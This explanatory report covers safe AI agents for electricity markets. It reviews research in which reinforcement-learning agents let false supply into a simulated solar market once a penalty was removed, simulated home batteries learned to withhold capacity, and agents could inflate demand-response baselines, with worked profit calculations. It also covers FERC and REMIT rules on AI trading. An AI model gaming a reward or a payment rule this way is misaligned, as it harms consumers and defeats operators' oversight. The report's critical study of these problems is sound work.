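SAGEflex (Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility) set out to bring such guarantees to devices at the edge of the grid, such as cars, heat pumps and home batteries. It was part of the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The University of Oxford's announcement, *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, quotes project leader Thomas Morstyn calling the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". It also states that missing safety guarantees have kept system operators and aggregators from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning at all.

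According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, the project ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. Morstyn's power systems laboratory worked with Jakob Foerster's group, which specializes in reinforcement learning. They planned a series of test problems of increasing size and difficulty, and a software platform for training and comparing agents on them. They also wanted to extend the platform to ARIA's "gatekeeper" approach, which aims to give autonomous systems quantitative safety guarantees, and to tell ARIA what power systems would need from that approach.

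Shortly before the project ended, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page listed two outputs. One was *GradMAP*, and the other used reinforcement learning to adjust the power limits of processors in AI data centres so that the centres could help stabilize the grid's frequency. The page does not describe either as a formal guarantee.

*GradMAP*'s main contribution is to speed up training with physics. It uses the power-flow equations to calculate how much a small change in each device's power would change the voltage violation, then corrects the policies accordingly, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning discovers which actions cause violations by trial and error. *GradMAP* also reuses each of these computationally intensive calculations for many small updates. Training 1,000 agents took 15 minutes on one workstation, and *GradMAP* reached the same operating cost three to five times faster than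 a version that recalculated everything at each update. A standard method in which each agent learned only from its own observations did not learn effectively.

The researchers then ran the agents on 31 consecutive days not used in training. *GradMAP* had the lowest total cost, about 12% below a simple baseline, and its violations were small and among the smallest of the methods compared. The baseline was easy to beat because it left the batteries idle and ran the generators at full power all the time, and the comparison did not include a conventional optimiser. All 31 days were in January, so they provide little evidence about solar exports in midsummer. Once the agents are running, the method needs neither communication between homes nor a central computer, but training requires an accurate network model, which the researchers assume an aggregator or network operator would have.

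## Artificial liquidity: market depth with no energy behind it

The safeguards described so far rely on accurate figures for how much energy each device can deliver. If the software takes this figure from a faulty meter, it may approve a trade that meets every limit in its model even though the energy does not exist.

A market is liquid if people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and its depth is the quantity on offer near the current price. Artificial liquidity is apparent supply or trading depth that isn't backed by deliverable energy. Suppose a neighbourhood market shows 50 kWh for sale in the next hour, but 10 kWh of that appears only because a meter is reading too high, so the real depth is 40 kWh. The market may set too low a price because supply looks plentiful, and a buyer may turn down energy elsewhere. Nobody loses power, because the wider grid supplies the missing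 10 kWh, but somebody has to pay for it.

This definition does not require intent. EU rules on wholesale energy markets, quoted in *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*, list deliberately misrepresenting available capacity as a form of manipulation, but a faulty meter can mislead a market in the same way without any intent to deceive.

### Wash trades, cancelled orders, virtual bids and forecast errors

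Several other practices also put quantities on the market that nobody will deliver. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if an ordinary buyer tried to take the displayed quantity.

In a wash trade, the same parties trade back and forth without changing their positions. ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, gives the example of a company that sold 1,000 MW to another company and bought the same volume back a few minutes later at the same price (ACER, 2021). Other traders could conclude that the market was deeper at that price than it was. The liquidity is artificial even if the first company owns a large power plant, because nobody else could have bought the energy.

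Layering and spoofing work through orders instead of completed trades. According to ACER's 2019 guidance, as carried by Mondo Visione, a trader places non-genuine orders on one side of the market in order to trade on the other. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply might display large offers to sell, wait for the price to fall, buy, and then cancel the offers. If another buyer accepts an offer first, the trader has to honour it. A trader with a working plant could do so, in which case the order was backed by energy and only the wish to sell was false. Such an order is deceptive, but it is artificial liquidity only if the trader could not have delivered the energy.

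Virtual bids have no energy behind them, but they are not deceptive. Several American markets let traders without a plant sell energy a day ahead and buy it back in real time. A trader who sells 10 MWh at $50 per MWh and buys it back at $45 per MWh earns $50, and such trades tend to bring the day-ahead and real-time prices closer together. The operator knows which bids are virtual and leaves them out when it checks whether enough plants will be running. Virtual bids would become artificial liquidity if the operator mistook them for physical supply.

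Honest forecast errors are harder to classify. If an aggregator sells 10 MWh of solar energy and clouds reduce its output to 7 MWh, 3 MWh of the offer had no energy behind it. One such day proves little, because a good forecast is too high on some days and too low on others. But an agent that sells 10 MWh every day and delivers 7 MWh on average is adding 3 MWh of depth that its owner has no reason to expect it can deliver. It can learn to do this without any false data if the imbalance price is usually below the sale price. Comparing promised and delivered energy over many days can detect this.

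### How a false reading becomes supply

In a wholesale auction, a person or a program decides how much to offer. In many local markets, software instead reads a home's solar output, subtracts what the home is using and offers the rest, so any error in the reading becomes an error in the offer. If a sensor gets stuck on its noon reading, the software will keep offering midday solar energy in the evening. If two apps register the same panel, the market counts its output twice. A dishonest owner or an intruder can produce the same kinds of error on purpose, and no one can tell the cause from the quantity offered alone.

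Sarrieddine and Tajeddine (2026), in *Quantity-Level FDIA in SDR-Based P2P Energy Trading*, simulated the effect of false quantities on a market of four microgrids. The market cleared every 15 minutes, and the price depended on the ratio of reported supply S to reported demand D:

*price = 80 + 40 × tanh(−ln(S ÷ D))*

The tanh function keeps the price between $40 per MWh, which the grid pays for surplus energy, and $120, which it charges. In one interval the ratio was 0.42 and the price was $108.03. The microgrid that supplied all the energy then reported 20% less than it had, and the price rose to $111.90. By the same formula, reporting 20% more would have lowered the price to about $103.80, even though no more energy was available.

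In 54 hours of falsified trading, the most costly pattern added 3.87 MWh of overstated supply and demand and changed participants' payments by $265, or $68 per false megawatt-hour. These payments are based on the market's schedule because Sarrieddine and Tajeddine did not model imbalance charges. In a real market, a later comparison with accurate meter readings would change some of the payments again, but if the meters caused the error, the comparison would repeat it.

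The physical flows were the same with and without the false reports, so measuring the flows could not have exposed them. Three detectors, limited to information available before the market cleared, caught between 7.82% and 12.14% of the false reports and wrongly flagged between 4.69% and 7.70% of the honest ones. A detector that flagged 5% of all reports at random would catch 5% of the false ones, so the best of the three was only about 2.4 times better than chance. The test was deliberately hard, with distortions of 5% to 20% and no independent limit on what each microgrid could offer.

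Physics can supply such a limit. A panel's maximum output is roughly

*maximum power = area × efficiency × sunlight × temperature correction*

A 30 m² panel with 20% efficiency produces at most 4.8 kW in sunlight of 800 W/m², before the temperature correction. A reported output of 7 kW is therefore impossible, as is any significant output at night. But if a tree shades the panel and the real output is 2.4 kW, a report of 4.7 kW passes a check against this limit and creates 2.3 kW of artificial supply.

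Ou, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a physical limit and a simple statistical filter in *SolarChain*, a simulated solar market, on 36,000 hourly reports, 1,800 of them false. The limit caught 86% of the false reports, and the filter caught all of them with no false alarms. However, the researchers had written these false reports themselves and made them easy to separate from the rest. When they tried false reports that stayed within the physical limit, a verifier that combined several rules caught none.

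Tightening the limit means rejecting more honest reports, because a weather model is never exact. With no tolerance above the calculated maximum, the check caught 57% of false reports near it but rejected 0.8% of honest ones, or about six hours a month for each panel. With a tolerance of 3%, it rejected almost no honest reports but caught none of the false ones near the limit. Storing reports on a blockchain doesn't help with this choice, because the ledger preserves whatever is entered, true or false.

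False data can also make a market look thinner than it is. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed P2P Energy Trading via Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2025) simulates a market in which participants' computers work out the trades jointly instead of sending bids to a central auctioneer. Coordinated false data prevented the calculation from converging, and the traded energy fell from about 301 kWh to values oscillating around 201 kWh.

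### The SolarChain-Eval benchmark

In these examples, the false supply came from a meter, an owner or an intruder. Ou, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *SolarChain-Eval*, asked whether a learning agent would make such supply more harmful. Their agent is a market-setting agent, and it never bids. Every hour it chooses three numbers for the whole market:

- the reward allocation α, the share of supply credited to producers in digital tokens
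- the liquidity injection ℓ, the share of supply that goes into a common pool for buyers
- the burn rate b, which controls how many tokens the market destroys and can lower demand in the simulation by up to 25%

The first two can't add up to more than 0.98.

The simulated market has 50 solar installations, ten each in Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and covers the 720 hours of April 2026. The temperatures and sunlight come from historical weather data for the five cities. Everything else is synthetic, including the panels, their reports, the demand and the trades. As in the companion *SolarChain* study, 1,800 of the 36,000 generation reports are false, and the data already marks them as rejected.

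Each episode covers one full day. Ou and colleagues trained agents with three methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, limited steps; soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages the agent to keep trying varied actions; and the deep Q-network (DQN) described earlier, which chooses among 125 fixed combinations of the three settings. They ran each method with three random seeds (different starting points for the random numbers used in training) and compared the agents with a fixed rule, random settings and a "myopic" rule that uses only current conditions. Each policy ran for 90 simulated days in total.

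The agent can't accept the good reports and refuse the bad ones. It decides only how strongly the market backs supply in general. With G for verified generation and X for invalid supply, the benchmark calculates

*β = min(α + ℓ, 0.98) ÷ 0.98*

*backed invalid supply = β × X*

*V = β × X ÷ (G + β × X)*

*artificial liquidity = ℓ × β × X*

The violation term V is the share of invalid energy in the market's recognized supply. Suppose there are 10 units of verified generation and 2 invalid units. If α + ℓ = 0.98, then β = 1 and V = 2/12, or 0.167. If α + ℓ = 0.25, then β = 0.255, the recognized supply includes only 0.51 invalid units, and V falls to about 0.049.

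Artificial liquidity changes even more, because ℓ appears in its formula twice, once directly and once through β. With α at 0.05, raising ℓ from 0.20 to 0.93 increases the false energy in the pool from 0.10 to 1.86 units. It also more than quadruples the verified energy in the pool, which a market with too little supply needs. An agent may therefore raise ℓ for a good reason and bring in false energy as a side effect.

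The benchmark's count of invalid supply is also broader than the definition of artificial liquidity used here. If a panel could have produced at most 3 kW but reports 5 kW, at least 2 kW of the reported power cannot exist. The benchmark counts all 5 kW as invalid. This is a reasonable way to treat an untrustworthy report, but the published totals of invalid supply may include some real energy.

### A reward that pays for energy nobody delivers

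The agent's reward for each hour is

*matched energy − other penalties − w × (V + β × X)*

The other penalties discourage falling liquidity, abrupt changes in settings, unmet demand and unequal treatment of the cities. The last term is the physics penalty, with weight w.

The physics penalty is necessary because matched energy includes false energy. Suppose buyers want 10 kWh and the pool holds 8 kWh of real energy and 2 kWh of false energy. The simulator records 10 kWh of successful trade. In a real community, the homes would draw the missing 2 kWh from the grid, and someone would pay for it. The simulator doesn't charge anyone for it, so without the penalty the agent earns as much from false energy as from real energy.

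The reward is misspecified because the designers want deliverable trade, but the main term in the score measures recorded trade. The physics penalty offsets the gain from false energy. Counting only delivered energy in the main term would remove that gain.

To test the penalty's effect, the researchers trained the agents again without it but still recorded violations. The benchmark also includes a language-model layer that can revise the agents' settings, but the figures below come from runs without that layer.

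| Policy | Reward with penalty | Mean V with penalty | Artificial liquidity with penalty (MWh per day) | Reward without penalty | Artificial liquidity without penalty (MWh per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | −23.38 | 0.487 | 0.1803 | – | – |
| Random | −25.46 | 0.477 | 0.1137 | – | – |
| Myopic rule | −23.08 | 0.478 | 0.1009 | – | – |
| PPO | −22.35 | 0.452 | 0.1453 | 0.27 | 0.2238 |
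| SAC | −22.26 | 0.446 | 0.0686 | 0.26 | 0.1925 |
| DQN | −23.23 | 0.469 | 0.1298 | 0.32 | 0.1874 |

With the full reward, PPO and SAC scored better than all three untrained policies, while DQN scored slightly worse than the myopic rule. SAC also produced the least artificial liquidity and the most trade, but its slippage, the extra cost that buyers pay when their own purchases move the price, was the highest of the six policies.

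Without the physics penalty, artificial liquidity rose by 0.0785 MWh a day for PPO, 0.1238 MWh for SAC and 0.0576 MWh for DQN. Slippage fell for all three. The simulator estimates slippage by dividing demand by the liquidity in the pool, so false energy lowers the estimate just as real energy does. Judging these markets by reward, depth and slippage would have favored the agents that put more false energy into the pool.

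### Did the agents exploit the false data?

Ou and colleagues conclude that agents exploit invalid generation and inflate liquidity when trained only for reward. The rewards at first seem to support this strongly, since they rose by 22.6 for PPO, 22.5 for SAC and 23.6 for DQN when the penalty was removed.

Nearly all of that gain comes from no longer deducting the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the agent found anything to exploit. With the penalty in place, each policy matched only about half a megawatt-hour a day, so even doubling its trade would have added only about half a point. PPO's average V of 0.452 adds up to 10.8 over 24 hours, and a weight of about 2 would turn this into a penalty of almost 22. The paper doesn't report the weight, so this is an estimate, but it fits the size of the gain.

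V itself is a poor guide to how much false energy is in the market. At night, verified generation is zero, and the formula becomes

*V = β × X ÷ (0 + β × X) = 1*

This holds for any positive β. A market with a single false watt at midnight therefore gets a V of 1, while the market with 2 invalid units among 12 at noon gets 0.167. April nights in these cities last around eleven hours. If each of those hours contained a false report, the night alone would contribute 0.458 to the daily average. The reported averages lie between 0.446 and 0.487, so most of the measured violation may come from hours with no solar energy to sell.

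An agent could avoid this only by setting both α and ℓ to zero at night. The recorded settings suggest that the lowest allowed values are about 0.05 and 0.2, in which case V is 1 whatever the agent does. An agent can't learn anything from a penalty that is the same for every action, but the penalty still lowers every policy's score, so removing it appears to have a large effect.

Artificial liquidity measured in megawatt-hours avoids both problems, and it rose for all three methods when the penalty was removed. The fixed rule, which involves no learning or reward, produced 0.1803 MWh of artificial liquidity a day, more than any agent trained with the full reward. Without the penalty, DQN produced 4% more than the fixed rule, SAC 7% more and PPO 24% more. Settings that back a lot of supply without regard to its quality are therefore enough to produce artificial liquidity in this market, even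 without a reward-seeking agent.

Without the penalty, the average liquidity injection setting rose from 0.40 to 0.85 for PPO, from 0.43 to 0.76 for SAC and from 0.52 to 0.76 for DQN. For SAC, putting the average settings into the formula predicts a 2.9-fold rise in artificial liquidity, close to the actual 2.8-fold rise, as would be expected if the agent simply put more supply of every kind into the pool. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and ignores which hours contained the false reports. It overestimates the rise for DQN (1.7-fold against an actual 1.4-fold) and fits PPO badly (4.2-fold against 1.5-fold).

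"Exploit" could mean two things here. An agent might have learned to inject more liquidity when false reports were plentiful, which is possible in principle because it observes both reported and verified generation. Or it might have learned that more liquidity is always better, regardless of false reports. Training the same agents on data with no false reports would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this control. If those agents also raised the liquidity injection to around 0.8, that would show a general preference for more supply.

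The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 90 simulated days for each method come from only three training runs. The paper doesn't describe separate days for training and testing, and nobody has published an independent replication. The simulation also didn't include buyers who might stop trusting the market after a few failed deliveries.

The experiment supports a useful conclusion, though a narrower one than the researchers drew. If a reward counts recorded trade and the simulator never penalizes missing energy, an agent has no reason to keep false supply out, and all three methods let in more false supply once the penalty was removed. The experiment doesn't establish that the agents recognized false reports and sought them out. It also provides little evidence about how a bidding agent would behave, because none of these agents could submit an offer.

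A designer could also take the decision away from the agent. In the companion *SolarChain* market, Ou and colleagues remove rejected reports before dividing supply between producers and the pool. With this rule, the 1,800 marked reports would create no liquidity, whatever settings the agent chose. The remaining risk would come from plausible false reports that the verifier can't detect.

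## Market manipulation and gaming of payment rules

An agent can also profit at other people's expense even when every meter is accurate and all the energy it trades exists. Its behaviour may be useful, harmful but lawful, or illegal, and the profits can look similar in each case. The terms arbitrage, market power, gaming and manipulation help to distinguish these cases.

Arbitrage means buying energy when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Suppose demand in the three-seller market rises to 115 MW for one evening hour, so that seller C sets the price at $90. If a battery that charged around noon supplied 5 MW, A and B would cover the other 110 MW and the price would fall to $40. Consumers would save $5,750, and the battery would earn $200.

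The battery's owner can earn more by selling less. If the battery supplies only 4 MW, C has to generate the last megawatt, the price stays at $90, and the owner earns $360. Holding back one megawatt earns the owner an extra $160 and costs consumers $5,750. This ability to profit by moving the price is called market power, and a seller has it whenever nobody else could replace its output cheaply.

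Gaming means following the wording of a payment rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a scheme that pays households to use less electricity than usual also rewards a household that first raises its usual consumption.

Manipulation is a legal term for conduct that market-abuse law forbids, usually because it deceives other traders or creates an artificial price. It overlaps with market power and gaming. A company that shuts down a working plant and reports a fault has used market power and lied about the reason for the shutdown. Gaming can also count as manipulation, even if the company filled in every form correctly.

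### Withholding in the three-seller market

When demand is 100 MW, seller A normally sells 60 MW at $40. Suppose A's owner offers only 40 MW. B then supplies its full 50 MW and C supplies 10 MW, so the price rises to $90. If each seller's offer equals its cost, the results for the hour are:

| | A offers 60 MW | A offers 40 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | $40 | $90 |
| A's profit | $1,200 | $2,800 |
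| B's profit | $0 | $2,500 |
| Cost of generation | $2,800 | $3,700 |
| Consumers' bill | $4,000 | $9,000 |

A loses $400 by giving up $20 on each of the 20 MW it withholds, but gains $2,000 by earning $50 more on each of the 40 MW it still sells, so it comes out $1,600 ahead. B gains $2,500 without doing anything. Consumers pay an extra $5,000, of which A and B keep $4,100. The other $900 is the added cost of replacing A's withheld energy with more expensive energy.

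In general, withholding pays when

*price rise × quantity still sold > lost margin × quantity withheld*

If a fourth seller offered 30 MW at $42, the same move would raise the price by only $2. A would gain $80 and lose $400. Market power therefore depends on the price gap between one offer and the next. A company that has none on most days can have a lot in an hour when supply is tight.

A could also offer all 60 MW but price 20 MW of it at $95. The effect on the market is the same, although the bid records show that the plant offered its full capacity. Economists call this economic withholding, as distinct from physical withholding, in which the seller doesn't offer the capacity at all.

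A learning agent can find either version without any concept of withholding. It tries a smaller offer, earns $2,800 instead of $1,200, and makes smaller offers more often. It can learn this only if its offers affect the market price. An agent that trains on past prices sees $40 whatever it offers, so it can't learn to withhold in training, although it might later if it keeps learning in the real market.

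### Withholding by simulated home batteries

Eschenbaum, Greber and Szehr (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Hedging*, studied learning agents in a market where prices respond to the agents' actions. They simulated communities of 4 to 62 households trading over 24 hourly periods, with synthetic weather and demand. Some households had solar panels and a 12 kWh battery, some had only panels, and some had neither. The price depended on the ratio of local supply to local demand, using the same formula as Shah and colleagues' Finnish community.

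The researchers compared two kinds of agent. Both used a small neural network to lower the household's own costs, based on its battery charge, demand and solar output and the hour of the day. They differed only in how they learned. The training software calculated how a change in a "price-aware" agent's behaviour would affect the market price, but treated the price as fixed for "price-unaware" agents. Only a price-aware agent could therefore learn that selling more lowers the price of everything it sells.

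In the community of four, a central planner that controlled every battery cut total costs by 6.1% compared with a simple rule that stores surplus solar energy and uses it when the home runs short. Price-unaware agents cut costs by 3.5% and price-aware agents by only 1.5%. The price-aware agents used less of their batteries' capacity and discharged more slowly in the evening, which kept the selling price up. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this capacity withholding and report that the effect faded as the community grew.

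Under the price formula, an agent can earn more by discharging its battery more slowly. Suppose the grid sells at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys at 5 cents. In each of two evening hours, the community needs 10 kWh and the neighbours supply 3 kWh. An agent with 4 kWh can sell it all in the first hour at 6.5 cents and earn about 26 cents, or sell half in each hour at 8 cents and earn 32 cents. Spreading the sale raises the buyers' total bill by only about 1%, and they still receive all the energy. Storing less energy does more harm, because the community then has to buy more from the grid in the evening.

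Nobody told the agents to withhold supply, but the price-aware ones received an exact calculation of how their sales moved the price, which a commercial agent would have to estimate from experience. The agents couldn't observe one another's bids, so each had learned to use its own market power. Unlike the agents in some studies of tacit collusion, they had no way to reward or punish a neighbour.

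A community can't count on agents to stay price-unaware. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe such agents as exploitable, which suggests that some owners would replace them. Owners of price-aware agents had little reason to switch away in a test with eight households, where retraining one agent while the others stayed the same would have saved its owner less than 1.5% on average. Adding more households helps only if they decide independently, because thirty batteries run by one aggregator to maximize their joint profit act as one large seller.

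The study's abstract also claims that the agents' trading smooths prices and lowers costs for households that don't trade actively, but the paper gives no separate figures for those households. They might well pay less than under the simple rule but more than with price-unaware agents, and a community choosing its software would need both comparisons.

The cost comparison is also weak because the study's "total cost" is the sum of the household bills, which, as the formulas are written, may not cover what the community owes the grid. Suppose one home generates 5 kWh and uses 3 kWh, while its neighbour generates nothing and uses 7 kWh. With the same grid prices as above, the neighbour pays 98 cents and the first home receives 16 cents, which leaves 82 cents. But the community must buy 5 kWh from the grid for 100 cents. This gap is proportionally larger than any of the reported savings, so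 some of the measured differences may reflect costs that shifted to the platform. The simulation also had no voltage or line limits. The study supports the claim that agents can learn to withhold in a small market, but its percentages are a poor guide to the damage in a real one.

### How an agent can inflate a baseline

A demand-response scheme pays customers to use less electricity when supply is tight. It can't measure energy that a customer didn't use, so it compares the meter reading with a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used otherwise:

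*paid reduction = baseline − metered consumption*

The Chinese news article *英国拉响警报* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a weakness in Britain's Demand Flexibility Service, where payment depends on a household's past consumption. If the operator usually calls for reductions at 7 p.m., an algorithm can make heat pumps or home batteries use more electricity at that hour on ordinary days. When the operator then asks for a reduction, the household appears to save far more than it does. The article relays a Bloomberg report on the warnings about gaming in Lucy Yu's independent review for the British government, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, published on 8 September 2026.

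Suppose a home would normally use 1 kWh between 7 and 8 p.m. On ordinary days, its agent moves some heating into that hour, which raises consumption to 2 kWh. On the day of the event, the agent goes back to 1 kWh, and the scheme pays for a reduction of 1 kWh even though the home has used what it would have used without the scheme. On the other days, the agent has added demand at an hour when the grid is often short of supply.

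The operator is paying the agent to remove demand that the agent itself created. Checking the meter won't expose this, because the home really did use 2 kWh on the ordinary days and 1 kWh on the day of the event.

The strategy pays when

*payment per kWh × number of events > extra cost per kWh × number of baseline days*

Suppose, for illustration, that the scheme sets the baseline as the average of ten ordinary weekdays and pays 50 cents for each kilowatt-hour of reduction, and that moving 1 kWh of heating to 7 p.m. costs the household 6 cents. Inflating the baseline by 1 kWh then costs 60 cents over the ten days. The household loses 10 cents if there is one event and makes 40 cents if there are two. If the scheme leaves event days out of the baseline, as a fair scheme normally would, several events in quick succession can all use the same ten inflated days.

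The cost depends on the device and the tariff. Charging a battery at 7 p.m. instead of overnight might cost 25 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $2.50 over ten days at one kilowatt-hour a day, so it would take six events to make a profit. Under a flat tariff, the only cost of moving the heating is paying for the heat that leaks out of the house, and a single event might be enough. Flat tariffs protect households from price spikes but also make this kind of gaming cheap.

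An operator can make baseline inflation more expensive by varying the time of events. If an event could fall in any of four evening hours, the agent would have to raise consumption in all four. In the heating example, the cost would rise to $2.40, and the household would need five events to profit. But the operator can't choose when the grid runs short, and an agent can forecast shortages from the weather. The operator can also base the payment on what similar homes outside the scheme use on the same day. A household's own past consumption then doesn't affect its payment, but an honest household may lose money if it has guests that evening.

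Whether a learning agent discovers the strategy depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that trains on separate days, as in several of the studies above, can't discover it, because the payment comes after the training day ends. Longer training periods may not be enough either. With half-hour steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a payment ten days away keeps only 0.8% of its value, compared with about 95% when γ is 0.9999, so at the lower value it has little effect on what the agent learns. A conventional optimiser that includes the baseline formula and plans two weeks ahead can find the strategy without any training.

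### Warnings and documented cases

凤凰网 writes as if algorithms were already collecting such payments on a large scale, but it names no company, household or sum of money. The passages it quotes from Yu's review are more cautious. They note that people already game the market, warn that AI can do so quickly, continuously and at scale, and urge regulators not to wait until the problem surfaces. That advice suggests regulators had not yet caught such systems. The quoted passages don't document a case in which an AI agent inflated a baseline.

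Cases of people inflating their baselines are well documented. In 2013, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States, settled with Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine that normally generated some of its own power. FERC's investigators concluded that the mill had cut its own generation while the grid operator was setting its baseline, which made its usual demand from the grid look higher than it was. The mill later resumed its normal generation and collected payments for reducing its demand. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty.

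A much larger case concerns payments for energy savings. In April 2026, FERC ordered six affiliated companies, known together as American Efficient, to return nearly $410 million in profits and pay a $722 million penalty. National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) explains that the companies sold grid operators reductions in demand that they attributed to efficient products such as light bulbs and refrigerators. FERC concluded that the companies neither owned nor controlled these reductions and that their programme wasn't designed to reduce demand.

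According to the law firm McGuireWoods, an April 2026 settlement concerned two California plants that each combine a wind farm with batteries. FERC's enforcement staff found that the way their owner, Terra-Gen, offered standby services broke both the market's rules and the federal rule against manipulation. The accounts of the Terra-Gen and American Efficient cases don't mention AI. They are evidence that companies game payment rules and that regulators will pursue it, but they don't show how often software discovers such strategies by itself.

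### What American and European law prohibits

Congress gave FERC explicit authority over market manipulation in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 (National Law Review, *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap*, 2026). The resulting rule, 18 C.F.R. § 1c.2, applies to wholesale electricity trades under FERC's jurisdiction. It prohibits schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements about important facts, and any practice that works as a fraud or deceit.

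A violation also requires scienter, meaning that somebody acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. When FERC adopted the rule in 2006, it defined fraud broadly to include actions whose purpose is to impair a well-functioning market. A trader can therefore break the rule without lying, but the purpose of the trade becomes even more important.

If seller A offers 40 MW and says nothing false, it may break a market rule requiring it to offer all its available capacity, but a fraud case would be difficult. If A blames a nonexistent fault, the false statement makes a fraud case much easier.

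The EU's main law on energy market manipulation is REMIT, the regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency. It covers the supply, transport and storage of electricity and gas, and was amended in 2024 (Mondaq, *Energy And Commodity Trading*). REMIT's definition of manipulation includes trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also includes securing an artificial price, unless the trader can show legitimate reasons and has followed accepted market practice.

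Most of this definition concerns effects, and only an attempt at manipulation expressly requires intent. Under REMIT, A's withholding could therefore be manipulation even if nobody at the company planned to raise the price. A could defend itself by showing that it needed the 20 MW for an urgent repair. If a neural network chose the offer, the company may struggle to give any reason unless it recorded how the network reached its decision. Member states set the penalties, and national law may still require proof of fault.

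The 2024 amendment added Article 5a, which deals with algorithmic trading. REMIT defines this as trading in which a computer decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. That description fits an autobidder. A company that trades this way has to

- set suitable trading limits and prevent erroneous orders
- make sure that the system complies with REMIT and the rules of the marketplace
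- test and monitor the system, and prepare for its failure
- tell the national regulator and ACER that it trades algorithmically

The regulator can then ask for a description of the trading strategy, its limits and its tests. These duties apply even if the company has never manipulated the market, so the regulator can act on poor controls before they cause harm.

Britain kept its own version of REMIT when it left the EU, and the 2024 amendment doesn't automatically apply there. Ofgem's guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), states that it complements existing legal obligations and does not replace them. A British company that uses an agent is therefore still subject to the ordinary rules on manipulation.

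### FERC's guidance on AI trading

On 19 November 2026, FERC released its 20th annual enforcement report, which includes its first compliance guidance on AI in energy trading. Under the guidance, as quoted in Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, the usual rules apply to companies that use AI. Relying on AI is neither a defence against an accusation of manipulation nor "a pathway around the scienter element". FERC will attribute manipulative trades to the company, and possibly to individual traders, even if software directed them.

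This settles who is responsible for the trade but not what that person or company intended. According to the guidance, how people train and monitor the system is "critical in determining the intent". An investigator could ask what behavior the agent was rewarded for, what the company saw in testing and what it did when the agent behaved strangely.

According to Baker Botts, the guidance recommends that companies test AI strategies on past market data, audit them regularly, and keep the prompts and instructions used in training. Companies should also teach traders that they remain responsible for trades an AI recommends, and guard against accidental misuse of information. For example, an AI system that shares a transmission company's data with its own trading affiliate could break FERC's rules even if nobody asked it to.

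The guidance also recommends training models to recognize and avoid manipulation, for example with trading data from past enforcement cases. Such training is easier for a program that classifies trades than for a bidding agent that learns from profit. The bidding agent's designer would have to turn the cases into a penalty or use them to build a separate check on the agent's bids. Either approach would work best against strategies similar to those in the cases. A check trained on false fault reports might miss a heat pump that runs at an unusual hour, because the heat pump never submits a bid.

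FERC accepts in its guidance that AI can "enhance—not undermine—market integrity" if a company combines it with a strong compliance programme, and it doesn't treat AI trading as suspect in itself. Baker Botts adds that a company that ignores the guidance may look bad in an investigation, and that even the appearance of manipulation can lead to a long, expensive investigation.

The guidance has less force than a rule. FERC's enforcement staff write the annual reports, and the *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) includes a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the Commission. According to Baker Botts, a federal court rather than FERC makes the final decision in a contested manipulation case, unless the company settles. Companies can therefore learn from the guidance what investigators will look for, but a court might take a different view of intent.

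### When nobody intended the strategy

An agent may find a manipulative strategy that nobody at the company wanted or imagined. If the rule against manipulation requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, no one seems punishable, since courts would not recognize software as having a state of mind. If the company escapes liability, it keeps the profit and customers bear the loss.

How much this matters depends on what the company knew. Suppose an aggregator's agent inflates the baselines of 5,000 homes. If the aggregator saw this in testing and deployed the agent anyway, it acted knowingly. If an employee reported it twice and a manager ignored both reports, a court could well find recklessness. If the aggregator tested the agent carefully, monitored it and stopped it as soon as the pattern appeared, there is little evidence of intent or recklessness. The hardest case is a company that never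 checked its agent's behavior. If the law strictly required knowledge, not checking would be the safest legal strategy, even though regulators want companies to check.

FERC receives detailed data on exchange trades, positions in related financial markets and activity in the organized electricity markets, according to the National Law Review. FERC can use such data to detect that a battery regularly sells less when prices are high, but not to determine whether the owner wanted to raise the price or had never examined the agent's bids.

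One response is to hold companies liable for negligence. A court would ask whether the company took the care a competent trader would have taken, without having to establish anyone's intent. American energy law already has a similar rule, which prohibits sellers authorized to charge market prices from giving FERC or a grid operator false information unless they exercised due diligence to prevent it. Negligence liability helps when a company never checked what its trading agent was doing.

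Negligence is hard to prove because nobody yet knows what competent supervision of a trading agent involves, and a company could argue that it couldn't have foreseen a new strategy. That argument is weaker each time someone describes the strategy in public. After Yu's review, an aggregator in Britain would find it hard to claim that baseline inflation was unforeseeable. But an agent that exploited a new loophole would still cause a loss without anyone having been negligent.

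Control duties, such as those in Article 5a of REMIT, avoid this problem by making the company responsible for its safeguards instead of for each strategy. The regulator only has to prove that the company failed to test or monitor the agent. But a company can run all the required tests and still miss the manipulation. A limit on order size catches an offer of 6,000 MW from a 60 MW plant, but an offer of 40 MW from the same plant looks normal. Baseline inflation might escape trading controls because the agent does it by switching on a heater.

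An effects-based rule goes further and corrects the result whatever the cause. Some American grid operators already do this. They compare each offer with an estimate of the seller's cost and replace it with a cost-based offer if it is far above the estimate and would substantially raise the market price. If A priced 20 MW at $95, the operator could reduce that offer to $20, and the market price would return to $40. No one would have to prove intent, and A would still receive a fair price. The method doesn't work if A never offers the 20 MW, so the market must also require sellers to offer their available capacity.

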